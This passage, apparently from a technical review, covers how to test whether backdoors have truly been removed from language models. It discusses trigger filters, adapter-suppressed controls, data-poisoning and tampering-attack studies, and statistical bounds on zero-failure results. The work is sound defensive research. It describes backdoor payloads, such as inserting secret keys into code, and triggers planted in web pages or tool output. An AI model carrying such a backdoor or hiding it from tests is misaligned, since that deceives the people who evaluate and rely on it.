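When the trigger is a known, fixed string, this filter reduces attack success to the rate for prompts without the trigger and leaves the model's abilities intact. That makes it a hard baseline to beat for any treatment that requires the trigger. Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other treatments but not with a filter. On Qwen3-4B, NEEDLE left attack success at 11.5% and 15.5% for the two backdoors that made the model refuse, and a filter would probably have done better.

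A removal method should be tested on the cases where a filter fails. A filter misses variants of the trigger that also work, such as a different RFC number. No filter can delete a trigger such as writing in French without changing the user's request. An agent can encounter the trigger in a web page or a tool's output, where a filter on the user's prompt won't catch it. Anyone who copies the weights gets the backdoor without the filter.

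Defenders can also filter the model's output. Fu and Gao combined their repair with a program that analyses the structure of the commands a model writes. The program intercepted malicious commands in all six families of disguise they tried. A bank might reasonably prefer such a layered defence, but its success would not show whether the weights still contain the backdoor.

The test for side effects needs inputs that share some feature with the trigger. If the trigger was a request in French, the tester should measure how well the treated model handles ordinary requests in French. If it was a code comment, the tester should try harmless comments of the same length and style. The tester should compare the treated model's answers with those of a clean model as well as the untreated one, because the backdoor may already have spoilt some of the untreated model's answers.

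### Checking a test on models with a known answer

Testers can check how far to trust the results by running the whole set of tests on models they already know to be clean or to have a hidden backdoor. A negative result is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone unless the same test gives a positive result on a model with a hidden backdoor, and a positive result is equally weak evidence of a backdoor if clean models produce it too.

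Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, did part of this for twelve measures of unlearning. They trained 30 versions of Llama-3.2-1B on facts about invented authors, presenting the facts as biographies, questions or paraphrases. Another 30 versions learned from similar material without those facts. They then calculated

faithfulness = AUROC(scores of models with the facts, scores of models without them)

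A useless measure would score 0.5. Counting the words an answer shares with the correct one scored only 0.79. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, scored 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how little of a text a model needs to complete the rest, scored 0.92.

They also tested how each measure behaved when they retrained about 400 unlearned models on the forgotten facts, after excluding any that had lost too much ability or did not seem to have forgotten. The reference was a model that had never seen the facts:

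r = rise in the reference model's score ÷ rise in the unlearned model's score

They capped r at 1. A low value means that the unlearned model recovered faster than the reference model learned, so it had probably not forgotten as the measure had indicated. Extraction strength scored 0.68 and truth ratio 0.43. Paraphrased probability, the model's probability for reworded answers, scored 0.98, but its faithfulness was the lowest of the twelve measures at 0.71. Extraction strength had the best overall score, which also accounted for rounding the weights. Probing performed so poorly in their setup that they left it out of the ranking.

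An important limitation of the faithfulness check for backdoors is that nobody had tried to make any of the 30 models with the facts hide them. A measure could separate those models perfectly from the clean ones and still miss knowledge that a treatment had suppressed. An untreated backdoored model is likewise too easy a positive control, because even plain attack success rate would detect it.

For a harder test case, a researcher could freeze a backdoored model and train a small adapter on top of it until the trigger stops working. The researcher can be certain that the backdoor is still there, because the original weights haven't changed and detaching the adapter restores it. The tests would run on the combined model, with the adapter merged into the weights so that testers can't see that one was added. The researcher should make several such models, using different kinds of suppression,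 because a test that catches one kind may miss another.

The negative controls should include clean models with the same adapter training. Otherwise, a test might detect only that someone trained an adapter to change the answers to certain prompts. If a set of tests catches 18 of 20 models with hidden backdoors and raises an alarm on 1 of 20 clean ones, we can use those rates to estimate how strongly a negative result counts as evidence against that kind of backdoor.

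### Planted poison as ground truth

Backdoors can also serve as a test of unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) poisoned about 1.5% of a model's training data, then gave each unlearning method all the poisoned examples as its forget set. Each method could use up to a tenth of the original training compute. They measured the poison's effect before and after unlearning, and compared the results with a model retrained without the poison.

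One of their targets was a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model, fine-tuned to judge film reviews. A trigger word such as "Disney" made it give the attacker's chosen verdict. None of the six unlearning methods they tried removed this backdoor, even when given a complete list of the poisoned examples.

They also invented a poison that does no visible harm. They added random noise ξ to some training examples, kept a record of the noise, and later calculated for each example

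I = (g · ξ) ÷ (ε‖g‖)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean version of the example, and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. I averages about zero if the model never trained on the noise, and the average is usually higher if it did. This measure detected traces of the poison after every unlearning method tested. Most of these methods had looked successful on a standard membership test, which uses the loss on an example to guess whether it was in the training data, but that test had little power to detect the examples even before unlearning.

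The choice of poison affected which methods appeared effective. Continued training on clean data worked well against a poison meant to lower an image classifier's accuracy. At the highest dose of poison, this training raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But it generally failed against poisons aimed at particular inputs. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, although they tested this explanation only on linear models.

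This makes it risky to treat the removal of one planted backdoor as evidence that another is gone. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) describes a case in a retriever, the model that selects documents for a search agent. The original backdoor cut the agent's score on one set of questions from 54.0% to 25.6% when the trigger was present. As a defence, the researchers planted a second backdoor that sent every triggered query to a single document, then trained it away. In a check on 512 training pairs, the second backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, but the original backdoor persisted. A defender who tested only the second backdoor would have wrongly concluded that both were gone.

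Testing a removal method on planted backdoors gives stronger evidence when the method fails than when it succeeds. If a method can't remove a planted backdoor even when given all of the backdoor's training examples, it probably shouldn't be trusted to remove an unknown one. Success shows only that the method works on backdoors like the planted one, so the planted backdoors should vary in trigger, payload and training method.

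### How well one attack predicts another

Running every possible test would take too long, so it would help to know which tests predict the results of the others. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied this for unlearning. They made 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, then tried to recover biology knowledge with eleven attacks. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six, called tampering attacks, changed the activations or weights.

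The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for some of the models, and their scores out of ten for general conversation. RR (representation rerouting) redirects activations on hazardous text, and TAR (tamper attack resistance) trains a model to withstand fine-tuning.

| | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
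| RR | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

A tester who used only prompts would have found almost none of the knowledge in the RR model, even though the model had kept most of it. TAR resisted tampering best, but its models could hardly converse.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a private attack by the UK AI Security Institute that the defences' developers had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of how much knowledge an unfamiliar prompt attack could recover. However, nearly all the models are checkpoints from eight training runs on the same base model, so they are less varied than 65 separately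 trained models would be.

The rule doesn't apply directly to backdoors, because enough fine-tuning on poisoned examples produces the payload even in a clean model. Pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text are more promising, because neither teaches the payload. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the success of these two attacks also correlated with the success of prompt-based attacks. Researchers could test many treated backdoors to see whether those that return after harmless fine-tuning are also the ones that respond to new variants of the trigger. No published study appears to have done this.

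The UK institute's practice of keeping some attacks secret from the developers is worth copying, because developers who repeatedly adjust a treatment until it passes a particular test may defeat the test without removing the backdoor. Dorna and colleagues allowed 27 rounds of tuning for each unlearning method, and they note that the field has not agreed which measures should be used to choose a model and which to judge it.

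### Why several passes may count as one

Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the eleven attacks worked. If all eleven fail to recover the knowledge, that is therefore much weaker evidence that it has been removed than eleven independent failures would be.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a treated model is equally likely to have lost its backdoor or to be hiding it, and that each of five tests misses a hidden backdoor 30% of the time. Clean models always pass. If the tests fail independently, a hidden backdoor gets past all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and after five passes the chance that the model is hiding one is also about 0.24%. If all five tests miss exactly the same backdoors, that chance is

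0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

which is what a single pass would have shown. Real tests fall somewhere in between. Testers can find out where by running the tests on models with hidden backdoors and counting how often two tests miss the same ones.

A combination of tests is therefore more useful when the tests could fail for different reasons. Five sets of rephrased prompts will all miss a backdoor if no prompt activates it. A relearning test depends on the weights making the backdoor easier to relearn, and a probe depends on reading the right layer and token. Che and colleagues likewise found that adding tampering attacks improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, and that the best combinations usually included several families of attack. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose modestly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

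Each test that changes the weights should start from a fresh copy of the treated model. If a tester fine-tunes a model on harmless text and then probes the same copy, the fine-tuning may have erased what the probe was meant to find.

### Why the worst result should count for most

An attacker needs only one trigger that works, and an average success rate can hide it. One treatment that Kim and colleagues compared with NEEDLE fine-tunes a model to give normal answers to ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted. Across six backdoors in Gemma-3-4B, it left an average attack success rate of 29%, but four of the backdoors were at 0.5% or below, and the two that insert a secret key into code were at 84% and 91.5%. The fine-tuning used general instructions, which may explain why it did so little against backdoors that act on programming requests.

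Averages can also hide side effects. Across six Qwen3-4B models, NEEDLE lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but only because of a 28.5-point fall in one model. In the other five, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points.

The way scores are combined can greatly change a method's rank. Dorna and colleagues scored each unlearning method on forgetting, privacy (how closely it matched a retrained model on membership tests) and general usefulness, then combined the three scores with a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest. Gradient difference got 0.97 for forgetting and 0.79 for usefulness but only 0.003 for privacy, so it came last of the eight methods. With an ordinary average, it would have come second. A model that had never seen the forgotten material scored just 0.31 on forgetting, so 0.97 was a sign of damage. For backdoors too, the target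 is the clean model's result, which may not be the lowest possible score.

Relying on the worst result increases false alarms, as does trying many variants of a trigger. A clean model with a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests has a 40% chance of failing at least one. The tester should therefore compare the treated model's worst result with the worst results of several clean models.

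### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose that a treated model produces no payload in n triggered prompts. If its true rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, zero failures in 100 prompts rules out failure rates above about 3%, and zero in 1,000 rules out rates above about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 payloads in a million triggered prompts. NEEDLE's 0% on the code backdoors appears to come from 200 prompts per backdoor, so the true rate for each could be as high as 1.5%.

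The prompts also have to be independent. Fu and Gao's repaired model produced no payloads in 1,000 tests, and they give an upper limit of 0.38%, using a slightly different formula. But the tests combined 50 instructions with 20 suffixes. If the payload's return depended mostly on the instruction, the experiment would be closer to 50 independent trials, with a limit of about 6%, and if it depended mostly on the suffix, it would be closer to 20, with a limit of about 14%. Fu and Gao allowed for the repeated instructions when they compared attack success before and after the repair, but not when they calculated this limit.

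The same arithmetic applies to the controls, so a set of tests that catches all 20 models with hidden backdoors could still miss about 14% of similar models.

The bound covers only the kind of input the tester sampled. Testing a thousand cooking questions with the exact trigger at the end gives no bound for programming tasks, a translated trigger, or a trigger at the start. If the tester doesn't know the trigger, zero failures on ordinary prompts show only that ordinary users will rarely see the payload.
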